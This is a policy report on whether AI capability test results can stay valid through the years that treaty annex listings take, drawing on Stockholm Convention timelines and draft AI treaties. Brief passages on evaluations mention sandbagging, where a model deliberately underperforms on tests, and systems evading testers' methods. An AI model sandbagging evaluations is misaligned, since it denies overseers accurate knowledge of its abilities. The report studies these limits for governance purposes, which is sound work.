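# Treaty Listing Times and the Short Shelf Life of AI Evaluation Evidence

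## How treaty lists are amended and what AI evaluations measure

Many international treaties control dangerous things by naming them in a list. The list is usually in an annex (called a schedule in some treaties), which states can change more easily than the main text. The main text sets out what states must do about anything on the list. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, and the Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, both work this way. Listing a chemical means adding it to the annex, so that the treaty's controls apply to it.

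Governments could in principle regulate artificial intelligence the same way, with an annex of dangerous capabilities such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Much of the evidence for listing a capability would come from tests of AI systems. Those results can go out of date within months, while a listing can take years. This report examines whether such evidence can support a decision made so much later.

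No treaty in force lists AI capabilities. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI contains general duties concerning human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but no annex of capabilities. Recent UN talks have not produced such a treaty either. A conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Four days later, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Researchers and campaigners have also drafted AI treaties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would select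 models by the computing power used to train them, though many would also use test results to decide whether a developer may continue. Any account of how an AI listing would fare therefore has to be inferred from the record of other treaties and from these drafts.

### From proposal to legal force

Treaties use annexes partly to keep the main text tidy. The drafting manual of ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre, recommends them for technical material that would be awkward in the body of a treaty, such as long lists and diagrams. An annex is still as binding on states as the rest of the treaty.

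The more important reason is that main texts are hard to change. The usual method is ratification, in which each state completes its own domestic procedure and deposits a formal document. The change takes effect once enough states have done so. This can fail. Between 1966 and 1973 states adopted a series of amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to *Conventions*, a guide by the UN's shipping agency (IMO). *Mechanisms for Amending the Protocol on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2006), a paper by a group of legal experts for the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), notes that many environmental treaties therefore reserve ratification for the main text and use a lighter procedure for technical annexes.

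States accept the lighter procedure because annexes are supposed to be technical. For example, UNFCCC's *Adoption and Amendment of Annexes to the Convention* reproduces the article of the UN climate convention that limits its annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive material. A list of controlled items is less purely technical, since every new entry changes what governments and companies may do. An annex of AI capabilities would be much less so, and states could reasonably want more say over each entry than over a form.

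A listing typically begins when a party, meaning a state that has joined the treaty, submits a proposal with supporting evidence. An expert review committee checks the proposal against the treaty's criteria. If the proposal passes, the committee assesses the danger in more depth, then considers which controls would work and what they would cost. The Stockholm Convention's committee does this in three stages, as IISD's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* explains. Governments designate the specialists who sit on it. The committee must seek consensus but may fall back on a two-thirds vote, according to the treaty text on InforMEA, the UN's online library of environmental agreements.

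The committee can only recommend a listing. The conference of the parties, the meeting of all states that have joined the treaty, makes the decision. It convenes at intervals, so a recommendation that misses one meeting has to wait for the next. Voting rules differ between treaties. The Stockholm conference can add a chemical by a three-fourths vote if every effort at consensus fails. The Rotterdam conference can add one to its main list only by consensus, so a single state can hold up an entry that all the others support.

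Even then, the listing does not bind anyone yet. The depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties, and a waiting period begins. It lasts a year under the Stockholm Convention, while the Rotterdam conference sets the end date in each decision on its main list. According to the legal experts in the UNECE paper, the delay is meant to let governments prepare the laws and administrative measures they will need.

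When the waiting period ends, the treaty's consent rule determines which parties the listing binds. Under an opt-out rule, it binds every party except those that have sent notice that they cannot accept it. Under an opt-in rule, it binds only the parties that have accepted it. (The UNECE experts used "opt-in" more narrowly, for a simple notice of acceptance without ratification, and found no environmental treaty with such a procedure. The wider sense is more useful for comparing treaties.) Some treaties use a stricter variant of the opt-out rule called tacit acceptance, in which an amendment takes effect automatically unless enough states object by a deadline.

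The Stockholm Convention combines both rules. By default, a new listing binds a state unless it opts out. But a state may declare on joining that new listings will bind it only once it ratifies them, even if the waiting period has ended. The University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* lists twenty countries that made this declaration, including China, India, Russia, Canada and South Korea.

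Such arrangements protect a state's control over its own obligations, but according to a United Nations handbook on the closing clauses of treaties, they can leave parties subject to different rules under the same treaty. In one of its examples, states enlarged the committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of the Child from ten members to eighteen. The amendment formally bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee would have had ten members for some countries and eighteen for others. The parties treated the change as binding on all. Such a split would be harder to ignore with a list of AI capabilities, because a developer could find it worthwhile to work from a country that had not accepted a new entry.

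Listing time, which runs from a proposal to the day the listing binds states, may therefore end on different dates for different parties. It can be one length for most parties, longer for those that opt in late, and indefinite for those that never opt in.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. This report covers evaluations of abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon.

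*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a way to test whether an AI model could help people carry out a biological weapons attack. Researchers ask novices to carry out a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. Suppose five out of 25 people succeed without the model and 15 out of 25 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, and luck is an unlikely explanation. If only nine had succeeded with the model, luck would be quite a plausible explanation, and the researchers would need to test more people before concluding much.

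Studies of this kind take time and expert staff, so developers also use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to run and lets anyone compare models. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers might interest an attacker. Benchmarks provide weaker evidence than these studies, because a model may answer biology questions very well and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench.

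Scores also depend on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out everything a system can do. Testers can word the request well, connect the system to software tools, give it extra training, or allow it more computing time. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of prompts can shift results significantly. A low score may also mean that the model refused to answer or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for both.

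Success on a test is stronger evidence than failure. If a system completes a hacking task under fair conditions, that is a lower-bound finding, meaning evidence that the system can do at least this much. If it fails, the test shows only that one system failed with one set of tools and prompts. An upper-bound finding is evidence that a system, or every existing system, cannot do a certain thing, and it requires a further argument that nobody else would get better results by trying harder. A claim about every existing system must also cover those that companies have built but not released. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, a position that Scholefield and colleagues report with approval.

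The same review describes the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. The apparent conflict with the previous point mostly disappears once the inference from score to ability is separated from the inference from ability to harm. Passing a biology quiz is good evidence of knowledge but poor evidence that a model could give practical help with a weapon. Failing it despite strong elicitation is reassuring, because a model without the basic knowledge is unlikely to manage the harder task. A review committee would have to make both inferences before recommending a listing, and better elicitation would help only with the first.

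### What the evidence has to survive

Every listing rests on a claim, for example that a certain class of AI systems gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. Evaluators test the claim first, states vote later, and the listing takes effect after that. The listing is sound only if the evidence still supports the claim both when states vote and when the listing takes effect. The evidence's shelf life, meaning how long it supports the claim, must therefore last at least from the tests until the listing takes effect. This period is longer than the listing time because the tests come before the proposal.

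A committee that relies on an outdated study might still be right about the danger. But states that opposed the listing could fairly object to the evidence, and the committee would have no good answer without new tests.

This problem largely doesn't affect chemicals. A compound that persists in soil when a government proposes listing it will still persist when the conference votes, and delay often improves the evidence. In 2025, according to IISD, the Stockholm committee put off a decision on a group of brominated dioxins and asked for more data on how far they travel and how they affect human health. With AI, evidence can fail during such a delay in at least three ways.

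One is saturation, which happens when systems improve until their scores bunch near the top of a benchmark and it no longer reliably separates the best from one another. Developers usually respond by writing harder tasks, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. A company can do that at any time. But if an annex defined a capability by a score on a named benchmark, states would have to amend the annex to replace the benchmark, and the replacement could saturate before the amendment took effect.

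Evidence also goes out of date when newer systems supersede the tested model. The result remains true of the old model, but the states voting on a listing care about the systems people will be using when it takes effect, and old scores may be a poor guide to those. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. A finding that no existing system can do something is especially vulnerable because one release can overturn it.

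Finally, the world can change while the test and the model stay the same. Software companies may fix the flaws that a model had learned to exploit, so that a worrying result on hacking no longer describes a present danger. Reassuring results can also become outdated. Some assessments clear a model because it cannot supply a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts regard as the main obstacle for would-be attackers. If a commercial service starts to provide that skill, the model's inability to supply it is no longer reassuring. Repeating the test on the same model could give the same score, so a review committee would notice the problem only by rechecking the test's assumptions about the threat.

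## Four views on whether test results can support a treaty listing

People who agree that test results go out of date and that listings are slow can still disagree about what a treaty should do. Some would keep test results out of the annex. Others would include them but word each entry so that an old result still supports it. A third group would speed up the listing procedure instead of changing the evidence. A fourth thinks slow review is worth having and that governments should deal with urgent dangers by other means.

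AI researchers have written about the limits of evaluations, and lawyers have written about how treaties change, but each group has mostly kept to its own subject. Several of the arguments below are therefore inferences from that work and have no named defender.

### Tests are the wrong basis

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose governance team wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, have made a detailed case against relying on evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what an evaluator has to assume before a failed test can count as evidence that a model is safe:

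1. The evaluators have thought of every route by which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks could not do the real, more complex task in some other way.
3. The evaluators have brought out everything relevant that the model can do.

They think evaluators might be able to justify all three assumptions where the worry is human misuse, provided that the evaluators have better access to the model than an attacker would, such as a version with no safety training. Where the worry is a system acting on its own, they are unsure how anyone could justify the second or third assumption, because the system might sandbag or use methods that its testers had never considered.

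The third assumption has already failed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes results from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Naptime project researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A committee that relied on the first figure would have underestimated the model even if it had voted immediately.

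A listing also has to make sense for systems that don't exist yet, which requires further assumptions. Companies usually look for a precursor capability, an easier skill that they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when it appears. This works only if the easier skill does come first and the gap is long enough for someone to notice and act. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests. There may even be no gap, if one underlying improvement produces both skills at once. A treaty body would have to make a much stronger assumption than a company does, because it would need enough warning to complete a listing, while a company only needs enough to halt its own training run.

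Most of this objection concerns failed tests, while a listing would normally rest on a successful one. Barnett and Thiergart accept that success at a task is conclusive evidence of ability, and that worrying results can help build support for restrictions. Their objection still matters for an annex, partly because an annex leaves everything that isn't on it uncontrolled. If states treat unlisted capabilities as safe, they are relying on the kind of negative finding that evaluations cannot support.

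Timing is also a problem. Evaluations, they write, "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken". If that is right, a committee that starts work only after a positive result will act too late, by the full time it takes to complete a listing. They conclude that evaluations should not be "the main determinant of policy decisions".

Barnett and Thiergart would put more of the burden on developers. Regulators would halt development if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result. Ageing evidence would be less of a problem under this rule, because when a finding expired, the developer would have to produce a new one or stop. Under an ordinary annex, the committee would have to find new evidence before it could act.

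Neither paper discusses treaty annexes, and neither rejects tests as a trigger for action. Barnett has since co-written a draft treaty that uses them this way. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit training by the amount of computing power. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they believe nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before its developers train it. Even so, the draft lets an international technical body pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. These sceptics are therefore willing to act on a test result when the action can follow at once, but they reject leaving development unrestricted until a result arrives.

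### Tests can work if states word the entry well

States could list a class of capability in the annex, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, without mentioning any test. They would use test results only to show that the danger is real. If a trial has shown that one system gives such help, that finding still holds after newer systems are released. Saturation wouldn't affect the entry either, because it contains no benchmark score. Regulators would still need tests to decide which systems the entry covers, but they could use whatever tests were current at the time.

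For a treaty listing based on test results to work, someone must have obtained a positive result by a method that governments find convincing. Developers must be able to tell from the listing's wording whether it applies to them, and an organization must keep testing after the listing.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti recommends starting with evidence that would leave policymakers and the public in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Researchers would then work backwards to tests that are practical to run and still persuasive.

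Rival governments would also have to accept the results. Ian Reynolds's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that states jointly develop and validate benchmarks for AI in national security. One might test whether a model that advises on foreign policy tends to favour escalation, and another whether a system that gives early warning of attack performs as expected. Experts from a range of interested states would help design them. Reynolds likens this to the measures the United States and the Soviet Union took during the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidental conflict. Reassuring states that military systems work is quite different from listing dangerous capabilities, but a government that had helped design a test would find it harder to dismiss the result.

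Reynolds expects verification to be difficult, because states may conceal systems that perform badly, or may stay out of the scheme to avoid revealing what they have. States would have at least as much reason to conceal a system that scored high on a test of dangerous capabilities. The proposal is also meant to strengthen American influence over AI standards and counter China's, so other governments might reasonably hesitate to treat its benchmarks as neutral evidence.

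Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that the law should require evaluation throughout a system's working life, though they write mainly about American public agencies that buy and use AI. They compare the usual methods by how long each one follows a system and whether it can show cause and effect. Benchmarks do poorly on both counts. They cover a short period before release, and a high score for a diagnostic tool doesn't show that fewer patients will get a wrong diagnosis. A trial with a control group can show this. In one trial they describe, staff who handled benefit claims in Colorado liked an AI tool that helped them establish facts, but the researchers did not find that it saved time.

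Treaty drafters could borrow this approach. The treaty text would fix the question that testers must answer and the duty to keep testing, but allow the tests to change.

Such duties can work badly, as Ho and colleagues show. A 1993 law told American agencies to set goals and report on them, and agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. Newer requirements to test AI rest on executive orders and guidance, which each administration can rewrite. In 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute and narrowed its focus, which left the future of a promising programme of realistic testing in doubt. A treaty that relied on national institutes for its evidence would be vulnerable to similar changes.

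The wording may be the hardest part. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks that states could in principle restrict systems by capability, but notes that nobody yet has a definition of capability levels that would withstand deliberate evasion. A developer that wanted to escape a broad entry would present tests that its system had failed. The regulator would then have to judge a negative result, which raises the difficulties that Barnett and Thiergart describe. Listing a class of capability therefore protects the entry from ageing evidence but leaves the problem with whoever applies it. That may still be an improvement, since a regulator can order new tests much faster than a conference can amend an annex.

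### The procedure is too slow

Some evidence would be good enough if states acted on it promptly. A trial that reveals a real danger in March might be a sound basis for a listing in June but a poor one three years later. Someone who holds this view would blame the slow listing procedure for the difference.

The argument assumes that much of the listing time, such as the wait for the next conference, does not improve anyone's understanding of the danger, and that states would be willing to give up some of the listing steps.

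States choose their treaty procedures and have changed them before to gain speed. They created conferences of the parties after 1972 to make managing environmental treaties more efficient and flexible, according to Fitzmaurice's (2023) review of the conferences' legal role. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, reports a clear trend toward treaties with their own amendment rules.

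Shorter deadlines alone might not be enough for AI. States could also use provisional listings, which apply temporarily during the full review, or rolling listings, in which they review each entry at short fixed intervals or after set events, then renew or drop it.

Suppose, for illustration, that test results stay reliable for nine months. A listing that took three years would rest on evidence that had long expired. But if a provisional listing took effect two months after the tests, and states renewed it every six months using new results that were also two months old, they would never rely on results more than eight months old.

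Scher and colleagues have drafted something similar. If inaction posed a security risk, the head of their technical body could immediately change the treaty's limits on computing power or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. At first the council would consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most responsive when few parties must approve a change. Their emergency power does not cover a list of capabilities, but states could use the same procedure for one.

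The trend toward amendment rules supports this view less than it seems to. More than half of the procedures in *Treaty amendment procedures* let any single party block a change. Only about 6 percent let a majority bind the remaining parties or force them out of the treaty. Treaties that are easier to adapt generally let unwilling states stay outside an amendment. An AI listing might therefore reach the annex sooner but bind fewer of the states that matter.

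Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that innovations in environmental treaties have not departed significantly from the principle of state consent, and asks whether they should. An AI annex with very fast listing would probably require such a departure, at least for a limited period, because states would have to accept controls before deciding whether they agreed with them.

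### Slow review is worth the wait

A faster procedure could also lose the benefits of long review, which gives other laboratories time to repeat a trial, developers a chance to answer its findings, and governments time to work out what burdens an entry would place on them before they accept it. If a committee lists the wrong capability, companies may lose useful products, and states will have less reason to trust its next recommendation. Treaties also have few ways to compel compliance, so they depend heavily on states keeping to rules they have willingly accepted.

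Finke offers some support for the point about compliance, although the paper is about when an AI agreement should loosen its limits and says little about how states should add new ones. Finke assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's chips, so the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a party's reputation. Parties are more likely to violate such an agreement if it preserves too little national sovereignty.

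Finke also expects a conflict between accuracy and verifiability, because the conditions that best reflect the real danger tend to be hard to check. A hurried committee could easily settle for something simple to check, such as a benchmark score.

But the same paper also poses a problem for defenders of slow review, because Finke expects governments to change their assessment of AI faster than their views on other policy matters, and to want a plausible way out when they do. If so, a government that supported a proposal at the start might oppose it by the time the listing took effect, and its consent would be out of date as well as the evidence.

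Defenders of slow review also have to assume that someone else, such as a national regulator or a smaller group of states, can control the danger while the conference deliberates. Scholefield and colleagues, for instance, recommend an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. In the sequence Finke suggests, restrictions would apply from the start, and a new organisation would then have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. This would fit the case for slow review well, because long deliberation is much less dangerous when controls are already in place.

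It is uncertain how much time such measures could gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Finke similarly puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Based on these rough figures, a national measure probably could not cover a review lasting several years, but an agreement between the two leading countries might come close. The case for slow review therefore depends heavily on which states act in the meantime.

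### Which views fit together

Several of these positions are compatible. Someone can distrust test results and also want quick amendments, as Scher and colleagues do. Careful wording is compatible with slow review, because an entry based on a lasting finding can still hold after a long wait. It would also suit a rolling procedure, in which states could keep an entry and update only the tests that regulators use to apply it.

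Supporters of speed and supporters of slow review disagree more directly, but both might accept a provisional listing that lapses unless the full conference confirms it. The deadline would have to be enforced, because if states routinely renewed provisional listings without finishing the review, the parties that wanted the review would lose its intended benefit.

Compromise is hardest over dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. If an annex requires positive test results, it cannot list a capability until someone shows that a system has it. Barnett and Thiergart think that waiting for such proof may be dangerous. A government with a profitable AI industry might reply that it cannot accept controls on an ability that no system has displayed.

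Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar split among researchers. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The dispute is over who should carry the burden of proof, so better wording or a faster procedure would not settle it.

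### What would settle the disagreement

States could list faster without learning any less about the danger if proposals spend most of the time waiting for meetings and signatures. But if scientific review takes most of the time, a shorter procedure would probably lead to more mistakes.

The faster evidence goes out of date, the faster the procedure would have to be. Modest reform might be enough if findings stayed valid for two years. If they stayed valid for only three months, even an annual conference would be too slow, and states would probably have to delegate decisions to a standing body.

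Some findings may stay valid much longer than others. The case for careful wording depends on the assumption that a demonstrated danger remains a danger. It would help to know how often positive results become obsolete, for example because companies fix the software flaws involved, and whether that rate differs between biological and cyber capabilities.

Anyone who rejects test results as a basis for listing also has to offer a better one. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but a limit on it also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable systems with the same amount. If every measure goes out of date, it is more useful to compare them by how quickly they do so and how easily states can correct them.

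Nobody knows how much a faster listing procedure would reduce states' willingness to accept new listings. If it led the main AI powers to opt out, ignore new entries or leave the treaty, a prompt listing could control less than a late one. If they stayed and complied, the only argument left for slow review would be that it is more accurate.

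## How long a Stockholm Convention listing takes and where the time goes

The Stockholm Convention is a good test of whether listing time goes mostly on review or on waiting. Its review committee has met about once a year since 2005, and most of its decisions have dates. The shortest timetable the calendar normally allows is about four years from a chemical's first screening to the day its listing binds most parties, and the committee finishes its work about halfway through.

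### The steps under Articles 8 and 22

Article 8 of the convention governs how a chemical is listed. The review committee works in three stages, each with its own annex setting out what members must consider (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, 2025).

Committee members first screen the chemical under Annex D, checking for evidence that it persists in the environment, builds up in living things, travels far from where people release it, and harms health or the environment. Passing this screening only leads to further review. Under Annex E, members draft a risk profile and decide whether the chemical is likely, because of its long-range transport, to do enough harm to warrant global action. Under Annex F, they write a risk management evaluation covering possible controls, their social and economic effects, and the alternatives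 to each use. The committee then recommends whether the conference should ban the chemical, restrict it, or require countries to reduce unintentional releases. Article 8 provides that a lack of full scientific certainty should not stop a proposal from moving forward.

The *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) requires the secretariat to send governments a proposed amendment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it, so the conference cannot act on a recommendation straight away.

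Under Article 22, the one-year wait before a listing takes legal force starts when the depositary, the United Nations, notifies the parties, not when the conference makes its decision. In 2022, notification added five months. The conference that listed PFHxS, a group of fluorinated chemicals with uses such as firefighting foam, ended on 17 June, according to a meeting summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The United Nations (2022) sent the parties the amendment, in the treaty's six official languages, on 16 November. Parties can opt out during the one-year wait, while those that must opt in are bound ninety days after they deposit their acceptance.

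### The shortest timetable

The committee usually meets in September or October. A chemical that clears one stage at each meeting needs two years to get from screening to a recommendation. The conference meets every two years, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties*, and will next meet in Panama City in April 2027.

The wait between recommendation and conference depends on whether the chemical passed screening in an even or an odd year. One that passed in September 2026 could get its recommendation in autumn 2028 and go to the conference in spring 2029. If the depositary again took five months, the listing would bind most parties around autumn 2030, four years after screening. A chemical that passed in autumn 2025 could get its recommendation in autumn 2027, but it would then wait eighteen months for the same conference,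 so the whole process would take five years from screening.

In the four-year case, the committee's review takes 24 months. The chemical then waits about seven months for the conference, five for the depositary and twelve for the listing to take effect.

Governments also need time to prepare a proposal before screening. The European Union was already consulting on one of its nominations in autumn 2025, about a year before the committee was due to screen it. If an AI annex followed this timetable, the test results in a proposal would be more than four years old when the listing took effect.

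### Three listings in 2025

In 2025 the conference listed chlorpyrifos, an insecticide; medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use in metalworking fluids and plastics; and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (PFCAs), which belong to the PFAS family of fluorinated chemicals.

All three passed screening at a meeting on 24–28 January 2022, the dates given in the BRS Secretariat's *Invitation for information following the decisions adopted* (2022), a letter from the office that serves the Stockholm Convention and two related treaties. The committee recommended all three in September 2024. The conference that listed them ran from 28 April to 9 May 2025, according to the BRS Secretariat's *Meetings of the conferences of the Parties* (2025). The process took three years and three months from screening to decision. If the depositary needed five months, as in 2022, the listings would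 bind most parties from around October 2026, over four and a half years after screening. The full listing time is longer, because governments submitted their proposals before the January 2022 meeting.

The three reached the same conference by different routes. The paraffins and the PFCAs moved quickly at first. The committee adopted their risk profiles in September 2022, eight months after screening, because during the pandemic it had held the screening meeting in January instead of the usual autumn. It adopted their risk management evaluations in October 2023 but asked for more work on exemptions for the PFCAs and on how to define the paraffins.

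The committee deferred its decision on chlorpyrifos in September 2022 after some members questioned how severe the chemical's effects were. It asked for evidence of harm from chlorpyrifos that had travelled long distances, according to the British government's *Request for information on substances proposed as Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs) 2022* (2022). The committee adopted the risk profile a year later and the risk management evaluation a year after that.

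None of this extra work delayed the listings. The conference did not meet between spring 2023 and spring 2025, so even a final recommendation in October 2023 would have had to wait until 2025.

The committee used the spare year well on the paraffins. Some members wanted to define them by chlorine content, which is easier for producers to apply. Others preferred to define them by groups of closely related molecules, so that no product containing harmful ones could escape the listing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024) reports that the Swiss member, Andreas Buser, pointed to laboratory methods, developed since Britain and others first discussed the proposal, for measuring these groups.

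### Ten years in committee

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, close relatives of the medium-chain group, took far longer. They entered the risk-profile stage in 2006 and returned to the agenda several times before the committee recommended listing them at its twelfth meeting, in 2016. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annexes A and C to the Stockholm Convention* (2017) records that the conference listed them at its next meeting, in spring 2017. The committee's own work and disagreements therefore took up nearly all of the decade before the decision.

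Some countries took years longer to bring a listing into force. Canada has to opt in to each new listing, and the one for short-chain paraffins came into force there on 1 August 2022, according to Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022). That was more than five years after the conference's decision and nearly sixteen after the risk-profile stage began. Six amendments came into force for Canada that day, the oldest adopted in 2011.

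That oldest amendment listed endosulfan, a pesticide that had also divided the committee. Members decided by majority vote at all three stages. Endosulfan passed screening in 2008 and the conference listed it in 2011, about as fast as the calendar allows. This shows that a listing need not take ten years when the committee seriously disagrees, if members are willing to vote.

### The 2025 deferral

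In October 2025, the committee considered a draft risk profile for brominated dioxins and furans, which form as by-products when people burn waste or process plastics containing certain flame retardants. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that most members wanted to adopt it, but Xuezhi Xiao of China, Amit Raj of India and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives objected.

Xiao called the data fragmented. Buser, who had drafted the profile, accepted this because up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible and data exist for only some. The draft filled some gaps with data from related chemicals. Xiao also wanted studies of cancer in humans and evidence that local sources had not caused the contamination.

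Supporters cited Article 8 on scientific uncertainty and asked the objectors for evidence that the chemicals did not meet the criteria. Xiao replied that the burden of proof was on those who wanted the proposal to advance. The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, suggested adopting the profile and collecting the missing information during the next stage. Fifteen members spoke in favour, but Xiao rejected the suggestion and opposed a vote, so the committee deferred the decision by a year, although the convention allowed a vote.

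The BRS Secretariat (2025) said afterwards that the chemicals met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants, but that members had not fully agreed on whether they warranted global controls. In *chemical review panel delays action*, IPEN, a network of environmental groups, blamed a few individuals for blocking progress.

Another year is unlikely to produce the evidence the objectors wanted. Long-serving members said it was nearly impossible to link long-range transport, exposure and harm in a single chain, and one member could recall only a single chemical for which the committee had conclusive information of this kind. The committee usually establishes each property separately and infers that the chemical will do harm far from its source. Some participants worried that asking for more in this case would raise the standard for every later proposal.

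The deferral will probably delay a listing decision by two years. If the committee had adopted the profile in 2025, it could have finished the risk management evaluation in September 2026, in time for the 2027 conference. The earliest realistic date is now 2029. The 2027 conference has no new chemical to list, whereas every previous conference since 2009 had added at least one. Chlorpyrifos was also deferred for a year, but this caused no delay at the conference stage because the deferral came at a different point in the two-year cycle.

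The Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* gives the committee's agenda for 21–25 September 2026, which included a revised profile of the brominated dioxins and the first screening of two flame retardants. Norway had proposed DBDPE, which manufacturers use in electronics, vehicles, building materials and textiles. The European Union had proposed TBPH, which also softens plastics. If both passed screening, they could be listed in spring 2029 at the earliest, and the listings could take effect around autumn 2030. One missed stage would push the decision to 2031. The dioxins have a year to spare, so a second deferral in 2026 would still leave time for the 2029 conference.

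| Chemical | Passed screening | Recommended | Conference decision | Screening to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2016 | 2017 | More than 10 years |
| Endosulfan | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 | Less than 3 years |
| The three 2025 listings | January 2022 | September 2024 | Spring 2025 | 3 years 3 months |
| Brominated dioxins | September 2024 | 2027 at the earliest | 2029 at the earliest | At least 4½ years |
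| DBDPE and TBPH | September 2026, if they passed | 2028 at the earliest | 2029 at the earliest | At least 2½ years |

### Which delays states could cut

Collecting outside evidence fills only part of the year between committee meetings. On 8 October, after the 2025 deferral, the secretariat asked for information by 5 December, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Information pursuant to POPRC-21* (2025). It then invited comments on a revised draft from 2 March to 10 April 2026, according to the Convention's *Call for information and follow-up to the twenty-first meeting*. The two periods total about fourteen of the fifty weeks between meetings. Drafting and revision took up some of the rest, but it is hard to tell how much.

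The committee has sometimes worked faster. In September 2022, it adopted two risk profiles eight months after screening and recommended listing two plastic additives, UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus, according to Japan's economy ministry (METI, 2022). Both additives had cleared the risk-profile stage only that January.

Those two cases also show the risk of hurrying the final stage. In 2025 the conference reopened the entry for UV-328 to permit its use in aerospace sealants. Semiconductor and medical device companies have recently learned that Dechlorane Plus is in their supply chains. One long-serving committee member wondered whether the committee had got some listings wrong because it lacked information from users. An aerospace industry group called the Annex F stage too short, and the Finnish member, Timo Seppälä, saw benefits in allowing two years for some chemicals. More time may not be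 enough, though. Medium-chain paraffins got two years between the risk profile and the final recommendation, and governments still raised unexpected uses at the conference.

States could more safely save time after the committee has finished. In the extreme case of PFHxS, the committee recommended listing in 2019, but the pandemic disrupted the conference's schedule and the conference did not decide until June 2022. An annual conference would cut the wait for some chemicals by up to a year while keeping the six months' notice. It would have limited the likely delay from the dioxin deferral to one year. It also seems possible to shorten the depositary's five months, since the committee and the conference have both finished by then.

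The final year is harder to cut because governments and companies use it to prepare, even though it adds nothing to the scientific review. In February 2026, nine months after the conference, South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment told companies which exemptions they could apply for in *Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions* (2026). A shorter wait would leave less time for such preparation and for governments to decide whether to opt out.

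Voting could save the most time in contested cases, but it could also weaken the review if the committee would have used that time well. The extra year on chlorpyrifos seems to have been useful, since it ended with the committee adopting the profile. A year spent looking for proof that scientists can rarely provide is much harder to defend.

If states held the conference every year and cut the depositary's step to one month, a chemical that met no objections would take about three years and eight months from screening to legal force, compared with four or five years now. If each committee stage also took eight months instead of twelve, the total would be about three years. To get a listing in less than a year, states would have to change the review itself, the notice period and the final wait.

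### Exemptions that the committee had not reviewed

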